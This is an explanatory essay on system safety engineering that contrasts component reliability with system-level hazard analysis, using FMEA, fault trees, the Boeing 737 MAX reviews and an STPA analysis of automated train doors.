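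Reliability depends less on context than safety does. In Leveson's example, a gun fires as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but it is not safe in the mall. She concedes that heat or magnetic interference can make a component less reliable. A reliability figure comes with stated conditions, though, and engineers could state conditions for safety too. The Inquiry Board thought that suppliers of all mission-critical equipment should have to declare its limits. A declared velocity limit would have helped on Ariane 5 only if somebody who knew the trajectory had checked the limit against it.

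### When taking a system apart works

Studying things part by part has been extremely successful in physics and engineering. Leveson calls this method analytic reduction and identifies three assumptions behind it. The parts must be independent enough that separating them does not distort the results, which rules out feedback loops. Each part must behave the same alone as it does in the whole. The interactions between parts must be simple enough to study separately from the parts.

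A bookshelf usually meets these conditions. If one box makes it sag by 2 millimetres in the middle and another makes it sag by 3, both together make it sag by about 5. An engineer can test the boxes one at a time and add the results, unless the combined load is heavy enough to bend the shelf permanently. Systems theorists call this kind of system "organised simplicity".

Other systems have too many parts to study individually but behave regularly on average. Nobody can follow every molecule in a tank of gas, but the molecules are so numerous and move so randomly that statistics predict the pressure very well. Systems theorists call this "unorganised complexity". Leveson places many modern engineered systems, along with biological and social ones, in a third group, "organised complexity". These systems have too many interactions for complete analysis and too much structure for averages to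 be reliable.

The two inertial reference systems on Ariane 5 show why the failure rates of individual components are not enough to calculate the failure rate of the whole system. Both units ran the same software on the same trajectory, so the overflow that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other. If each unit had instead failed independently on one flight in a thousand, both would have failed together on only one flight in a million.

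Feedback can also make a part behave differently in a system than it does alone. Kopetz and colleagues give the example of sensors in an industrial plant that send alarm messages over a shared network. If a sensor gets no acknowledgement in time, it sends the message again. Testing one sensor alone would show only the benefit of this, which is that a message lost on the first try can still get through. But when a serious fault sets off many alarms at once, the network slows down and acknowledgements arrive late. The sensors then repeat their messages, which slows the network further, until it may stop delivering alarms just when the operators need them.

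The assumptions behind analytic reduction do not have to hold perfectly. Kopetz and colleagues cite the social scientist Herbert Simon's principle of "near decomposability", which holds that the behaviour at each level of a system is nearly independent of the levels above and below. An approximate model that ignores the details at other levels is therefore usually good enough. A circuit designer can treat millions of transistors as identical, even though the atoms in each are probably arranged differently. This is one reason component analysis is so useful in ordinary engineering, but safety often depends on rare conditions in which small or indirect interactions can suddenly matter. Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks were not meant to interact, but in 2000 debris from a burst tyre led to a ruptured tank.

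### Where to stop

If safety depends on context, it is not obvious where the context ends. If an engineer has to know the plant to judge whether a valve is safe, they should also have to know the surrounding town to judge the plant, and the region to judge the town. Leveson accepts that every system is part of a larger one, so it seems to follow that nobody can call anything safe. But if it is acceptable to take a plant's surroundings as given, the company that makes the valve may reasonably ask why it cannot take the valve's surroundings as given too.

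In practice engineers choose the system's boundary, and Leveson admits that the choice is arbitrary. The designers of a chemical plant cannot control the wind or where people live, so she would draw the boundary around the plant and define the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. The designers should also give the local authorities the information they need for emergency planning, while zoning and evacuation remain the government's responsibility.

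The definition of a hazard already assumes the worst conditions outside the plant's boundary, so designers who could prevent every release would not need to know which way the wind blows. They would still have to assume some things about the surroundings, such as that the electricity supply stays within certain limits. They would then conclude that the plant is safe as long as those assumptions hold.

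This works less well for the valve. A valve that springs shut when the power fails may be right for a fuel line but wrong for a cooling-water line, where a valve that stays open would be better. Neither behaviour is safe in the worst surroundings. To judge usefully whether the valve is safe, its maker would have to assume so much about the plant that the assumptions would amount to a description of it. Far fewer assumptions may be enough to judge the plant as a whole. The difference is a matter of degree, and it does not identify one correct boundary for the analysis.

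American aviation regulators certify complete aircraft, engines and propellers, and according to Rushby they certify other components only as part of one of these. An engine is itself a component of an aircraft, so what they certify does not have to be the largest system. Rushby wants smaller components to be certified separately too, because he thinks that examining everything in context is becoming ruinously expensive. In *Composing Safe Systems*, he considers it infeasible at present to guarantee safety by reasoning about components separately, but thinks that researchers should find out why and what they can do about it.

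Drawing the system boundary too narrowly can lead engineers to compromise a design unnecessarily. Leveson gives the example of a hazard in launching a spacecraft, which engineers might control through the spacecraft, the launch site, the launch procedures or some combination. If they consider only the spacecraft, they may have to accept a heavier or less capable design when a change in procedure would have removed the hazard.

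Problems can also arise where two systems share responsibility. Air traffic controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart, and an on-board collision avoidance system warns pilots when another aircraft gets too close. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after a controller told one crew to descend and the on-board system told them to climb. Leveson attributes the collision partly to a failure to resolve this kind of conflict in advance. Finding the conflict required looking at both systems together, so choosing a boundary had only postponed part of the problem.

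Assumptions about a system's surroundings can also stop being true. Leveson notes that companies often build dangerous plants far from any town, but people then move closer because they work there or the land is cheap. Every real plant has some risk of a release, and the level of risk that its owners and regulators accepted probably depended on how few people lived nearby. Once more people live close to the plant, somebody has to reassess its safety, even if nothing inside it has changed.

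## Why hazards trace down to components but not back up

Verdicts on separate parts leave out too much to settle whether a system is safe. A project manager might therefore ask for more than verdicts. The people who know each part could list everything it can do, rightly or wrongly, and somebody could work out from the lists what might go wrong with the whole. Leveson thinks that safety analysis has to run the other way. Engineers who know a hazard can work out what each component must and must not do, but engineers who know only what the components do cannot recover the hazards. Set out in steps, the argument is:

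1. A hazard is a state of the whole system, and it arises from a combination of things that the components and their surroundings are doing.
2. Given a hazard and a description of how the system works, an analyst can find the component behaviours that help to produce it, and the circumstances in which each one does so.
3. The same behaviour can help to produce a hazard in some circumstances and help to prevent one in others.
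4. A description of one component leaves out what the rest of the system is doing.
5. So nobody can work out from descriptions of the components, taken singly, which hazards they can produce.

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft on the runway. Opening them can be dangerous or necessary, depending on the situation, as two accidents in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Traditional Hazard Analysis* illustrate. In 1991 a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 opened in flight over Thailand, and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board. At Warsaw, an airliner landed in a crosswind with one wheel touching first, and its wheels then hydroplaned. The control logic required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut before the reversers could open, so they stayed shut when the pilots needed them. The pilots could not override the logic.

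Someone who studied only the reverser would learn that it can open and that it can stay shut, but not when either is dangerous. Aviation engineers know this because they understand aircraft. After the Lauda Air accident, Boeing added locks that keep the reversers shut unless the landing gear is tilted as it is on the ground, a requirement for one component that came from a hazard of the whole aircraft.

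Even complete lists of dangerous behaviours would not be enough. Suppose one plant uses pump A to fill a tank and pump B to empty it at the same rate. At another plant, both pumps push cooling water through a pipe that can carry only one pump's flow.

| Pump A | Pump B | Filling and emptying a tank | Cooling through one pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Safe | Pipe bursts |
| On | Off | Tank overflows | Safe |
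| Off | On | Tank runs dry | Safe |
| Off | Off | Safe | Plant overheats |

At both plants, an engineer who lists the behaviours of each pump that can contribute to a hazard will list running and standing still. Yet every combination of these behaviours that is safe at one plant is hazardous at the other.

### Forward and backward search

In a forward search, safety analysts start from an event, usually in a component, such as a pump stopping, and work up to its effects on the system. In a backward search, they start from an outcome, such as a hazard, and work down to what could have led to it. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) sorts the common methods by direction, with fault trees running from hazard to fault and FMEA from fault to hazard.

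MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates backward search with a teaching story about the Washington Monument. The stone is crumbling because cleaners use harsh chemicals to remove pigeon droppings. The pigeons come to eat spiders, the spiders come to eat gnats, and the gnats come for the lights at dusk. The remedy is to turn the lights on later. Each question in the chain is fairly easy, because the answer only has to explain one thing. Someone who started by asking what could follow from turning on the lights would have an enormous number of consequences to consider, and little reason to pick out the gnats.

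### A failure modes and effects analysis

FMEA, which dates from an American military procedure of 1949, is the standard forward method. The analyst lists the components, the ways each can fail, the causes of each failure, and its effects, first on the immediate surroundings and then on the system. In an MIT OpenCourseWare example, the main hoist motor of an overhead crane stops because of defective bearings. The local effect is that the hoist cannot rise and its brake holds it in place, and the system effect is that the load hangs still. Even this one entry is correct only if a second component, the brake, works. Whether a hanging load is dangerous depends on what it is and who is underneath.

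The fail-safe gas cooker has an igniter, a safety valve that springs shut when it gets no signal from the flame sensor, and an extractor fan above the cooker. To light the burner, the cook turns the knob and holds it in for a few seconds, which keeps the safety valve open until the sensor has warmed up.

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniter | No spark | Worn electrode | Burner does not light | Gas escapes until the cook lets go of the knob |
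| Flame sensor | No signal although there is a flame | Broken wire | Safety valve shuts | Burner goes out |
| Flame sensor | Signal although there is no flame | Faulty electronics | Safety valve stays open | None while the burner is lit; gas escapes if the flame goes out |
| Safety valve | Sticks shut | Corrosion | No gas reaches the burner | Nobody can cook |
| Safety valve | Sticks open | Dirt | Valve does not respond to the sensor | None while the burner is lit; gas escapes if the flame goes out |
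| Extractor fan | Does not run | Burnt-out motor | Air stays in the kitchen | Smells linger; any escaped gas builds up |

The parts' manufacturers could fill in the first three columns. The igniter's maker knows that electrodes wear out, but can't say how long gas will escape without knowing how the knob works. The broken sensor wire and the valve that sticks shut stop the cooking but endanger no one. FMEA worksheets, which can run to thousands of pages, contain many rows like these because the method was designed for reliability.

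The false flame signal and the valve that sticks open are the dangerous faults in the table, but an inspector who tested either one with the burner lit would notice nothing. To complete the last column, the analyst has to ask whether the flame could go out while the gas is on. A draught could put it out, but a draught is not a component failure, so it has no row. The analyst needs similar knowledge to complete the last row. A fan specialist would probably write that smells linger, and only someone already thinking about gas leaks would add the rest of the entry.

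FMEA is good at finding single points of failure, especially in mechanical systems. An analyst who examines the rubber seals in a car's brakes soon sees a reason to add a second hydraulic circuit. But FMEA covers one failure at a time, so the table has no row for the combination of a false flame signal, a draughty evening and a fan that is off.

### A fault tree for the same cooker

Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes down an unwanted event, asks what would directly produce it, and repeats the question for each answer. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For the cooker, the unwanted event is that unburnt gas builds up in the kitchen. It takes all three of these (AND):

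- The burner is on but unlit, because (OR)
  - a draught blows the flame out,
  - a pan boils over onto it, or
  - the igniter gives no spark.
- The safety valve is open, because (OR)
  - the sensor signals a flame that is not there,
  - the valve sticks open, or
  - the cook is holding the knob in.
- The fan is not clearing the gas, because (OR)
  - its motor has burnt out, or
  - nobody has switched it on.

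A "minimal cut set" is a smallest combination of events that is enough to produce the top event. Here each one takes one event from each branch, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. In two of the 18, every event is a component failure: the igniter gives no spark, the fan's motor has burnt out, and either the sensor or the safety valve is faulty. In another two, no component fails. A draught or a spill keeps putting the flame out while the cook holds the knob in and the fan is off. The cook would have to keep holding the knob in, since a few seconds releases little gas, but the tree has no place to record how long anything lasts. MIT OpenCourseWare lists delays among the things that fault trees capture poorly.

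Four of the six FMEA rows appear in the tree. The other two do not, because their only effect is a spoiled meal. Four of the tree's eight events have no FMEA row because they are not component failures.

The tree also depends on knowledge of the whole cooker and kitchen. The AND gate at the top assumes that a working fan clears gas as fast as an unlit burner releases it. If the fan is too weak, the hazard no longer requires the fan to fail, and any of nine pairs of events is enough to cause it. The tree's advantage is that the analyst uses this knowledge to answer definite questions about one hazard, whereas the FMEA analyst has to use it to work out what a broken wire might lead to.

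### The number of combinations

An analyst could extend a forward search from single failures to combinations. A system of 100 components with three failure modes each has 300 possible single failures. There are 4,950 ways to choose two components, and each can fail in three ways, which gives 4,950 × 3 × 3 = 44,550 pairs of failures. There are 161,700 ways to choose three components, which gives 161,700 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 4,365,900 combinations of three failures.

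| Failures at the same time | Combinations | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 5 hours |
| Two | 44,550 | About 19 weeks of 40 hours |
| Three | 4,365,900 | About 36 years of 2,000 hours |

The cooker's hazard requires three simultaneous events, so an analyst who checked only single events and pairs would miss it. The table also leaves out correct behaviour at the wrong moment, which mattered in the batch reactor. If each component also has two correct behaviours that might be badly timed, there are more than 20 million combinations of three events. The order of events can also matter, and three events can occur in six different orders.

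An analyst who starts from a hazard can skip most of these combinations, because at each step they consider only what contributes to it. Even so, some projects have produced more than 2,500 pages of fault trees, according to MIT OpenCourseWare.

A computer can check millions of combinations, so their number alone does not rule out forward search. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes one such approach, FFIP, in which engineers simulate how faults spread through a system, including between parts that are not normally connected. This can reveal system-level failures that an ordinary FMEA would miss. But the simulation needs a model of how the parts affect each other, and somebody has to decide which outcomes count as hazardous. Both require knowledge that separate descriptions of the components leave out, however fast the computer is.

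### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Two official reviews examined how Boeing and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had assessed the flight-control function involved. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

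The function was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold, and it did not check one sensor against the other. On both accident flights the left sensor read higher than the right, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

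Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. In a functional hazard assessment, its engineers listed ways the aircraft's functions could go wrong and rated how serious each would be. They rated uncommanded MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements for the equipment would be.

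To test the hazard, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that the test concerned how pilots would respond "regardless of underlying cause", so the simulator did not reproduce the false sensor reading. In the real aircraft, that reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these effects.

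The rating depended on four assumptions about pilots. They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls. Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately adjust the trim to relieve the force on the column. They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

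JATR examined the assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over one degree, which a pilot should easily overcome. JATR found no studies that supported the four-second figure, and airline pilots in a NASA study had taken substantially longer. On the Lion Air flight, the first automatic movement lasted ten seconds.

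Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But according to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt spoke of a gap between the assumptions and what the crews had faced, with several alarms and alerts at once.

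Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing presented the tanker version's successful record to regulators as sufficient evidence. As with the guidance software on Ariane 5, the record came from a different vehicle. The tanker's version worked only at high speed, and Boeing's safety assessment covered a version of the MAX software with the same limit. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after that change, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case. However, the NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing decided to make the change, and the rating stayed the same.

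The angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX are the best evidence here for the asymmetry, because the effects of a sensor failure changed when engineers added MCAS elsewhere in the aircraft. Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one side gives no reading and the other gives a false one. It had already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. It did not separately analyse the apparently milder case of one false reading. On earlier 737s, a false reading could confuse the crew with alerts. On the MAX, it could also make MCAS push the nose down while the crew dealt with those alerts.

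JATR found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Boeing had produced many of them by revising documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several. Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but the information reached disconnected groups in pieces. The team believed that a full description would probably have led the FAA to ask for a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. JATR did not object to several documents, as long as someone had analysed the function as a whole.

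Members of the team recommended a complete top-down assessment, starting from the whole aircraft, whenever a manufacturer adds a function. Boeing did start from a hazard, but one of the steps it missed was working upwards from a component to its effects. An analyst working down from uncommanded MCAS activation would reach the false sensor reading, but would then have to trace the other effects of that reading to find the shaking column and the alerts. A thorough FMEA of the sensor, done with full knowledge of the new aircraft, could have revealed the same combination of effects.

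A better method might not have been enough either. JATR reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS.

### Why engineers search in both directions

A forward search from a component, by someone who understands the system, can reveal hazards that are on nobody's list. The Pave Low engineer worked up from one radar circuit to a command to fly at zero altitude. He did not need to be given that hazard in advance, because he knew what the radar controlled and that the aircraft must not hit the ground. His case and the 737 MAX make it hard to defend the claim that analysis can only run downwards.

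Backward search cannot do this, since it has to start from something on the list. It can also go wrong when engineers misjudge a hazard they know about. Before the Lauda Air accident, Boeing insisted that a thrust reverser could not open in flight. In a 1982 test, pilots slowed an aircraft to 250 knots, opened a reverser and kept control. The FAA accepted the result, although the test covered only fairly slow flight.

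Aviation guidance therefore combines the two directions. ARP4761A, which the standards body SAE International issued in December 2023, describes a process that begins with the hazards of the aircraft's functions. As the design develops, engineers use fault trees to work out requirements for its systems. Once they have designed the components in detail, they use FMEA to find how these can fail and feed the results back into the trees. They also go through the aircraft compartment by compartment, looking for events, such as a burst pipe, that could damage everything nearby. A burst pipe can damage two systems that share no wiring and have different designers, so neither designer's analysis is likely to include it.

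A top-down analysis can still miss hazards that arise without failures. The cooker's fault tree has 18 minimal cut sets, but an analyst who considered only component failures would have found two. Real trees can have the same omission. MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces part of a 1983 tree for TCAS, the on-board collision avoidance system, and that part has no path in which equipment displays a conflict alert but the air traffic controller never notices it. Leveson wants an analysis to start from hazards and to include correct behaviour at the wrong time or in the wrong conditions. Fault trees do the first, but whether they do the second depends on who draws them. In her 2011 book, Leveson complained that fault trees and FMEA had changed very little while digital components had replaced analogue ones almost everywhere. This was part of the reason she developed her own method, STPA.

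### The asymmetry that remains

An analyst needs knowledge of the whole system to work either up from a sensor or down from a crash. Without it, a forward search stops at the local effects and a backward search never gets beyond the hazard. A backward search can start earlier, though. An engineer can state that gas must not build up in a kitchen before anyone has designed a cooker, and can use that hazard to decide what the cooker's parts should do. An FMEA can't begin without a fairly detailed design, and filling in its last column requires somebody who can recognise a hazard.

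Knowing a hazard is also useful even when the analysis of its causes is incomplete. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that people can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship could sink. A list of every way the ship's pumps can break would not suggest lifeboats to anyone who had not thought about sinking.

This section's title is too strong in one respect, because a hazard can be rebuilt from component requirements if they include enough context. Write the state of a system with two parts as (a, b), and a hazard as a set H of such states. For each behaviour a of the first part, the dangerous circumstances are all the b for which (a, b) is in H. H determines these circumstances, and pairing every a with its dangerous circumstances gives back exactly H. In the tank example, "pump A must not run while pump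 B is off, or stand still while pump B is on" contains the whole hazard. The hazard can't be recovered from "Pump A can be dangerous when running", which leaves out the state of pump B.

Engineers can therefore trace requirements back up if they have recorded where each one came from. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her 2011 book, Leveson recommends an unbroken record linking high-level requirements to component designs and operating procedures, with the reasons for each decision. An engineer who wants to change a valve can then look up which hazard its requirement was meant to prevent. On the 737 MAX, according to JATR, Boeing recorded its assumptions in separate coordination sheets instead of the database that held the requirements. JATR saw no obvious way for engineers to check whether those assumptions still held as the design changed.

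## From system hazards to component requirements

Engineers who know a system's hazards still have to turn them into requirements that a programmer or a door manufacturer can work to. Leveson's procedure for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on her theory of how accidents happen, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP).

### Accidents as inadequate control

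STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A **controller** is a person, computer or organisation that tries to keep a process within limits. It influences the process through **control actions**, such as a command to open a valve, and gets **feedback** about the results, such as a pressure reading. It chooses its actions using a **process model**, its current picture of the process. In software this may be only a few stored variables, while in a person engineers usually call it a mental model. According to STAMP, losses happen when control is inadequate and the system violates a safety constraint.

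A controller can follow its rules correctly and still cause an accident if its process model is wrong. The software on Mars Polar Lander probably stored "touchdown" for a leg while the lander was still in the air, and so cut the engines. That would have been the right action if the lander had touched down.

Leveson describes a similar problem involving people at Shell's Moerdijk plant, where operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. They thought it was warming up too slowly, so they added heat. They had no indication of how fast the temperature was rising, which is hard to judge in those conditions. They and the designers also believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid that warmed the reactor, could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. As the pressure rose, an automatic system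 closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. The reactor exploded, although according to Leveson the physical protections had all worked as designed until then.

Controllers usually have other controllers above them. Managers control operators through training and instructions, and regulators control companies through rules and inspections. At Moerdijk the operators had written the start-up instructions themselves, although they lacked the necessary experience, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Government inspectors checked that the company had the right documents, but made only a few spot checks of whether anyone followed them.

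Component failures can also make control inadequate. A broken sensor gives wrong feedback, and a broken valve does not carry out its command. In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) say that STAMP covers every cause of accidents. This makes STAMP hard to test, because if every accident counts as inadequate control, no accident could show that the theory is wrong. It makes more sense to judge STAMP by whether it leads analysts to ask useful questions.

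### The four steps

STPA works through those questions in a fixed order, although analysts often return to earlier steps as they learn more.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | What stakeholders want to avoid, and the system boundary | A short list of hazards, and a safety constraint for each |
| 2. Control structure | The constraints, and as much of the design as exists | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback |
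| 3. Unsafe control actions | Each command in the diagram, and the hazards | The contexts in which each command is dangerous, and constraints on each controller |
| 4. Causal scenarios | The unsafe control actions, and the diagram with sensors and motors added | Explanations of how a hazard could arise, and requirements that prevent it |

Leveson reports that engineers use STPA widely in aviation, defence and the car industry. Railway studies include *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation* (Suzuki, 2025), on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to the Superconductive Maglev System* (Yokoyama, 2026).

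Automated train doors are a much simpler railway example that is enough to show every step. The example comes from Thomas (2013), *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised. Doors are a real danger even on ordinary trains. Jubert (2015), *Human-based Solutions For Open-door Train Departures*, studied 46 trains that left with their doors open on Paris regional lines between November 2005 and December 2012, about six a year.

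### Step 1: losses and hazards

Thomas considers three ways the doors could contribute to a loss. Someone could fall out of the train, a closing door could hit someone, or people could be trapped inside during an emergency. An "emergency" here means any condition that requires people to evacuate. With one change, his hazards are:

- H-1: The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: The doors are open while the train is moving, or while it is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency.
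- H-3: People cannot leave the train during an emergency.

The change is the exception for emergencies in H-2, which makes the hazard consistent with Thomas's later tables. His version prohibits open doors anywhere outside a station, but the tables allow the doors to open in a tunnel if people have to get out.

Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. The train doors must not close on a person in the doorway. They must stay shut while the train is moving and, except in an emergency, while it is stopped away from a platform. People must be able to leave the train during an emergency. Analysts can also add constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if the train starts with a door open, something must detect this and stop the train.

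Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, even for a complex system. People can review a list that short and notice what is missing, and later steps add the detail. They also advise against naming components in the hazards. An analyst who wrote "the door motor fails" as a hazard would then look for reasons why motors fail, and could easily overlook a working motor that opens the doors at full speed because of a wrong command. Naming a component also assumes a design, and STPA is most useful before a design exists.

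Thomas's first two hazards mention doors, which is reasonable because he is analysing the door system. But an analyst responsible for the whole train should start with a broader hazard, such as "people can fall from the train", which also covers falls through windows and gaps between carriages.

Other common mistakes also make a hazard definition useless. "The train is in an unsafe state" does not specify what to prevent. "The train is moving" describes a state required for normal operation. "There is ice on the platform" describes a condition that may be outside the designers' control, in which case they should ask what state of the train would make the ice dangerous.

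### Step 2: the control structure

The door controller can send four commands to the motor that moves the doors: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Sensors report whether the doors are open and whether someone is in the doorway, and the controller uses these reports to update its process model and select its next command. Other parts of the train have to supply the other information the controller needs: whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform and whether there is an emergency.

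The hazards determine what information the controller needs. H-1 involves a person in the doorway, H-2 involves movement and platforms, and both H-2 and H-3 involve emergencies. The controller's process model must therefore include each of these facts, and the controller needs feedback to keep each one up to date. If the design has no signal for platform alignment, the analysts have found a flaw before considering any failures.

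The diagram shows who can command what and who receives which information. At this stage it does not matter whether the controller is a computer or a guard with a key. Leveson and Thomas warn against reading the drawing as a wiring diagram or assuming that a command will always arrive and be obeyed. An arrow from controller to motor means only that the system has some way to send the command. They also advise against vague labels such as "status", because an analyst cannot tell from them whether the controller gets the information it needs.

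Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the diagram usually does not show purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread. For example, it would not show that the cable to the door motor runs past a battery that can catch fire. The compartment-by-compartment search that aircraft engineers use is better suited to such problems.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

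An **unsafe control action** is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. This can happen in four ways:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that leads to a hazard.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

A complete entry includes the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard, as in "the door controller gives the open command while the train is moving (H-2)". Context is as essential here as it was for the thrust reversers.

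Thomas finds the contexts systematically by combining the facts in the controller's process model. The first three for the open command are whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform and whether there is an emergency. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts:

| Train | Aligned with platform? | Emergency? | Giving the open command | Withholding the open command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
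| Moving | Yes | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Yes | Yes | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | No | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | No | Yes | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | No | Not hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | Yes | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Not hazardous | Hazardous |

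Giving the command is hazardous in five contexts because of H-2, and withholding it is hazardous in two because of H-3. Neither is hazardous when the train is stopped at a platform and there is no emergency. Keeping the doors shut then would annoy passengers, but annoyance is not among the losses being analysed.

We can turn the table into a requirement for the controller. Let G be the set of contexts in which giving the command to open the doors is hazardous, and W the set in which withholding it is hazardous. The controller's rule is the set R of contexts in which it gives the command. The rule is safe if R contains everything in W and nothing in G. A safe rule exists only if G and W do not overlap, because in a context that belonged to both, either choice would be hazardous.

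For the doors, G has five members, W has two, and they do not overlap. That leaves one context in which the designers can choose, so there are two safe rules. The doors open at stations under one rule and only in emergencies under the other. The second rule is equally safe by this table but would not serve a railway's needs. Thomas therefore adds ordinary functions, such as letting people off at their stop, in a separate step.

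Timing adds further requirements. If the train has stopped in an emergency, the controller must give the open command within a time limit set by the designers. If the doors move only while the command lasts, ending it too soon could leave a gap too narrow for people to get through.

The table also leaves out whether someone is in the doorway. Thomas includes this when he considers withholding the command, which doubles the number of contexts to 16. The harmless case is then no longer always harmless, because if the doors are closing on someone at a platform, failing to reopen them is hazardous.

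Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, so analysts have to keep the facts general. If Thomas had listed fire, smoke and toxic gas separately, the table above would have had 32 rows. The table includes only facts that matter to one of the hazards, which also limits its growth.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but Thomas acknowledges that finding the contexts in which an action is unsafe still depends on the analyst. A case on British trains shows how an analyst could miss one. According to Network Rail's *Class 390 Door Steps*, passengers were falling from trains in stations, and nobody fully understood why until a station camera recorded one of the incidents. The retractable step at the door went limp if someone pressed a door button while the step was partway through its cycle.

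These trains were presumably stopped at platforms with no emergency, the one context in which the table shows no hazard either way. None of the three hazards covers a step that gives way, so an analyst who noticed the problem with the button would have found a dangerous command that matched none of them. Leveson and Thomas advise revising the hazards when this happens, but an analyst can only do so after noticing the command.

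Analysts also make mistakes when they write down the contexts. "The controller opens the doors, causing an injury" gives the outcome but not the circumstances, so nobody can turn it into a rule. "The controller opens the doors when it wrongly registers the train as stopped" includes one possible cause, so the analyst may overlook the others. Analysts also leave out unsafe commands because a backup should prevent any harm. Leveson and Thomas include these commands because the backup may fail or be inadequate, and the designers would want to prevent them anyway.

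### An emergency on a moving train

If a fire breaks out while the train is moving, opening the doors could let people fall out. Thomas marks withholding the door-open command as "not hazardous", presumably because opening them would not let anyone leave safely. But people still cannot get out safely, so H-3 exists whatever the door controller does.

Unless the emergency ends by itself, the train has to stop before people can leave. This creates a requirement for a different component, the brake controller, which must apply the brakes when there is an emergency on a moving train. Thomas suggests this requirement, along with giving passengers a way into neighbouring carriages while the train slows down.

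An analysis of the doors alone would not produce this requirement, because doors that stay shut on a moving train are working correctly. Someone who studied only the brakes would know that they can stop the train, but not that the passengers cannot get out until it stops.

Railway engineers would probably fit emergency brakes without STPA, but it is harder to decide how quickly each part must work. Suppose people must be able to start leaving within 60 seconds of an alarm. If the train takes 45 seconds to stop, the doors have 15 seconds to open. Doors that take 20 seconds would be too slow for this train but acceptable on one that stops in 35 seconds, so neither the brake manufacturer nor the door manufacturer can tell from its own product alone whether it is fast enough.

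The braking requirement may itself need to take more of the system into account. If the train is in a long tunnel, it might be better to continue to the next station than to stop and let people out into smoke. Somebody who knows the line has to make that decision.

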